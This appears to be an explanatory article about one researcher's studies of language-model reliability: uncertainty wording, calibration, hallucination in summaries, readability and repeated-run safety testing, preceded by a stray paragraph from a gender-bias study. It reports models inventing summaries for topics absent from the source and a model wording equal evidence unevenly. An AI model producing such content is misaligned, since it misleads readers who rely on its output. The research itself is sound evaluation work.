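They also listed their study's limits. It covers only "he" and "she" in English, and a single model wrote all the new sentences, which may have left its own quirks in them. Six computer science researchers checked 100 examples from each generated set and judged 97% of them neutral on average. The word counts come from the Pile, but several of the models were trained on other text. The test measures the probability of ready-made sentences, and the researchers cautioned that the results may not apply to particular uses. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe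 the chatbots people use in late 2026.

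## Reliability: uncertainty, hallucination and readability in language models

Suppose someone asks a language model when a bridge opened and pastes in an email from Ana, a local guide, who writes that it was "probably 1966". To use the email well, the model has to estimate how sure Ana is, perhaps about 70%. The model also assigns its own probability to 1966, say 60%, and is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers to which it assigns that probability are right. The reader sees only a fluent paragraph about the bridge, without either number, and may end up 95% sure of the date.

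At Irvine, Belém has studied how language models interpret other people's doubt, how well they estimate their own accuracy, and how readers interpret their answers. A model that interprets Ana's email correctly can still be overconfident about its own answers, and a well-calibrated model can still write as if it were certain.

### How sure is "probably"?

Phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely" are called uncertainty expressions. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States what such phrases meant. The participants read sentences like "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated the probability Sonia had in mind, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The researchers combined 14 phrases with 60 statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that the speaker's boss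 has two pets, which kept the participants' own knowledge out of their answers. Ten language models, all from 2024 or earlier, then did the same task.

An answer's score was the share of people who gave the same number for that phrase. Always choosing the most popular number would have scored 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, while Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, didn't consistently give higher numbers for more confident phrases.

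The score rewards the most popular answer, so the seven models' higher scores don't mean that they understand "likely" better than people do. Suppose half of all people put "likely" at 80%, a quarter at 70% and a quarter at 90%. A model that always answers 80% scores 50, while a person picked at random scores 37.5 on average. The models' answers varied much less than people's, which is a problem for researchers who want to use models in place of human participants.

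The models did worse when the truth of a statement could be judged from general knowledge. The researchers wrote 60 statements from easy trivia questions, half of them true and half false. A speaker who considers a statement "probable" is equally sure of it whether it is true or false, but the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points higher for true statements. People showed a much smaller difference. On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with gaps of 6 to 17 points.

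The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" but usually about 6 for "uncertain". If the larger figure is an average over the same six models, "possible" alone accounts for about half of the overall gap. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 earlier studies found that people broadly agree on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" as the notable exception. Because the word conveys so little, models may rely more on their prior knowledge.

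The bias can change what a reader learns. In June 2024, Belém and her colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a claim "probable", and it wrote a headline for each. When the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When it was the false claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote only that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline understates how sure the scientists in the passage were, though many readers would welcome its caution.

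There is less evidence on newer models. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some phrases but not others, and also diverged when the prompts used gendered roles or Chinese contexts. Those models are from the same generation as the ones Belém tested. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether a model's own knowledge distorts its judgement of what someone else believes. GPT-5 showed no such bias, while GPT-4o reasoned less well about other people's beliefs. The bias in Belém's study may therefore have shrunk, but Yongsatianchot's task didn't involve phrases like "probably". In October 2026, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) still described how models diverge from people on such phrases, using the values people gave them in studies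 going back to 1967.

### What readers think a model knows

A model's own confidence can be fairly accurate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among multiple-choice answers. But chatbot users normally see only the model's text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost as a result. Belém is the fourth of its eight authors.

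In the experiments, 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

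They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | average confidence in group b − share correct in group b |

where n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. If all the answers had 90% confidence and 60% were right, the error would be 0.30. They also measured discrimination by the AUC, here the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence can't tell anyone which answers to doubt. The two can come apart in practice too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that good calibration didn't necessarily mean good ranking of errors.

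With the models' ordinary explanations, readers did worse on both measures. The models' internal confidence had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also clearly overconfident. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to cover the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a chatbot's performance on easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

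In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. Readers responded strongly to the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words didn't help readers spot errors, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Feedzai's fraud analysts had also felt more certain when given explanations, but they hadn't made better decisions.

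Steyvers and his colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the existing responses, keeping only those where the reader had happened to see "I am not sure" when confidence was low, "I am sure" when it was high, or the middle wording when it was in between. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset, but the experiment has not yet been run with a model that adjusts its wording this way.

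Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has another way to find the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

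### Getting better confidence from a model

When language models state their confidence in an answer as a number, the number is often too high. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give more accurate estimates. Each model answered every training question several times, and the researchers counted how often it repeated its most common answer. Because a repeated answer can still be wrong, they also checked how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. If answers given eight times out of ten were right only 55% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 55% for them.

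When the researchers skipped that check and trained GPT-4.1-mini on agreement alone, its calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the full method. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three question sets together.

| Questions | Used in training | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
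| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Calibration improved greatly on familiar kinds of question, but accuracy barely changed, so the gain didn't come from better answers. On the three unfamiliar sets, the average calibration error fell by only 0.03, and on TruthfulQA the error rose.

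The researchers also gave the models a second task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task didn't reliably help with the other, although both seem to require the same ability to judge which questions the model can answer. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks reduced its calibration error on medicine and law to 0.15. But Llama was worse at comparing questions after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone.

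In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models on scientific questions. They found that the models' stated confidence was systematically biased, while the frequency of an answer across repeated attempts gave the most reliable calibration. The drawback of using frequency is that a model must generate many answers to every question.

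Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoided that cost by measuring uncertainty inside the model as it answers. Their paper, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, has Belém among its eleven authors and deals with questions about a supplied text. They split the model's uncertainty about the next word into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

P is the model's probability distribution over possible next words, and P\* is that of an ideal model. H(P\*) is the uncertainty that even the ideal model would have, for instance because several wordings are equally good. KL(P\* ‖ P) measures how much the real model differs from the ideal one, and is the part of the uncertainty that indicates possible errors.

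Nobody knows P\*, so the researchers approximated it with the same model given the best possible prompt. They proved that, under this approximation, the shortfall is at most

2‖W‖ × ‖h\* − h‖

h and h\* are the internal states of the real and ideal models just before they choose a word, and W is the fixed matrix that turns such a state into word scores. The best prompt is also unknown, so they assumed that three features account for most of the distance: whether the model relies on the supplied text, understands it, and is honest. To find the first feature, they ran the model with the instruction "look at the context" and then with "use your own knowledge", and recorded how its internal state changed. They set the weight of each feature using a small number of answers marked right or wrong, 256 in the main tests.

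The proof covers the upper limit but not the choice of three features, so support for that choice has to come from tests. The researchers tested the method on three sets of questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 100 is perfect. The method came first, or tied for first, in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require combining Wikipedia passages, it scored 66.6, while the next best method scored 53.5. With Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, it scored 38.5, while the best other method scored 55.5. The researchers attributed this to the length of the stories, some of which exceeded the amount of text Mistral can process.

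### Errors in summaries of several documents

Summaries are harder to mark than short answers because they can be wrong in many ways. Belém's study at Megagon Labs examined hallucination in summaries, which usually means generated content that the source doesn't support. Belém and colleagues took 500 artificial news articles and 500 artificial conversations from an existing collection, each written to contain a known list of facts. They grouped these into sets of two to ten documents and asked five models from 2024 to list what each set said about a given subtopic.

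GPT-4o mini compared each bullet point in a summary with the facts on the list. It checked whether each covered the other, and the worse result counted. Any bullet point that matched no fact counted as hallucinated. Average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. Adding documents changed most models' rates by no more than five percentage points, but the summaries missed more of the relevant facts.

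The 75% figure includes true statements that don't belong in the summary, so it doesn't mean that models invented three quarters of what they wrote. The researchers checked more than 700 bullet points by hand, using summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, 52% to 79% of errors, depending on the model, were statements that added nothing, such as a paraphrase of the subtopic or a closing remark. Between 23% and 87% broke an instruction, for example by straying from the subtopic or repeating a point. Misrepresented details made up 11% to 36%, and fabrications no more than 9%. Some errors fell into more than one category.

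A test with missing topics gives clearer evidence that the models invent content. The researchers asked about subtopics that the documents didn't discuss and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79.35% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining about 71% of the time on news.

Simple fixes hardly helped. The researchers tried removing repeated points, off-topic points and paraphrases of the subtopic, and keeping only the first five bullet points. None of these changed the F1 score, which combines a summary's accuracy with its coverage of the relevant facts, by more than three percentage points. Keeping the first five worked best, which makes sense because later bullet points were more often wrong. The fixes reduced hallucinated content by up to seven points, but the summaries lost up to 6%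 of the relevant information.

### Whether people can read the answer

An accurate answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Older readability formulas, such as Flesch-Kincaid, use measures like syllables per word and words per sentence. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn et al., 2025), the paper from Belém's Capital One internship, examines how people judge readability. It uses 897 explanations written by GPT-4, which people had already rated as suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. Two of the researchers sorted the reasons people gave for 90 of these ratings. Word choice came up most often, but people also mentioned examples and analogies, and whether a topic belonged to a particular stage of education, neither of which a syllable count can detect.

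The researchers then compared 15 traditional measures with six based on language models, using five collections of English text. The three measures that used Llama 3.3 70B to judge readability matched human judgments best, with average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, had an average rank of 8.6. But another model-based measure, trained specifically to rate readability, came close to last, perhaps because nearly all the texts were clear enough to get the same rating.

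*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) independently reached a similar result. Six of the eight traditional measures it examined had a correlation below 0.3 with human judgements, and all five language models did better than any of the eight. However, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) warns that models may favour the smooth style of AI writing assistants, and advises against relying on a single model as judge. It applied six models to abstracts from a large AI conference between 1987 and 2024. The models rated readability as steady or slightly improving, with a marked rise after 2022, while every traditional formula showed a decline. The same bias could affect Belém's comparison, since one of its five collections was written by GPT-4.

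### Running the same test more than once

A model can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single run may give a misleading picture. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treat each prompt as having an unknown pass rate and estimate it from repeated runs. Belém is fourth of the five authors. If a prompt passes r times in n runs, the estimate is the distribution

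Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

where α and β describe what the evaluator assumed beforehand. With α = β = 1, which treats every pass rate as equally likely, eight passes in ten runs give an average estimate of 75%. The distribution also shows how uncertain that estimate is, and it narrows as the runs add up.

In the extended 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.4 nano answered 27 questions with web search. It got 17 right, or 63%, in a single run. Over repeated runs, its average pass rate was about 54%, and only about six questions had a pass rate above 90%. The 63% and 54% figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the model always chose the most probable next word in the single run, while the repeated runs included some randomness.

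In safety tests, the worst prompt can matter more than the average. GPT-4o mini refused most of 100 harmful requests almost every time. But the researchers estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, which would mean that someone making that request would nearly always get a harmful answer.

To limit the number of repeated runs, the method chooses the next prompt by how much another run should reduce the uncertainty about the overall result. On the web search questions and a set of simulated household tasks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing every prompt equally often. It saved almost no runs when the researchers counted how many of the harmful requests had a refusal rate above 95%. Most of those requests had refusal rates close to or above that threshold, so they all needed many runs.
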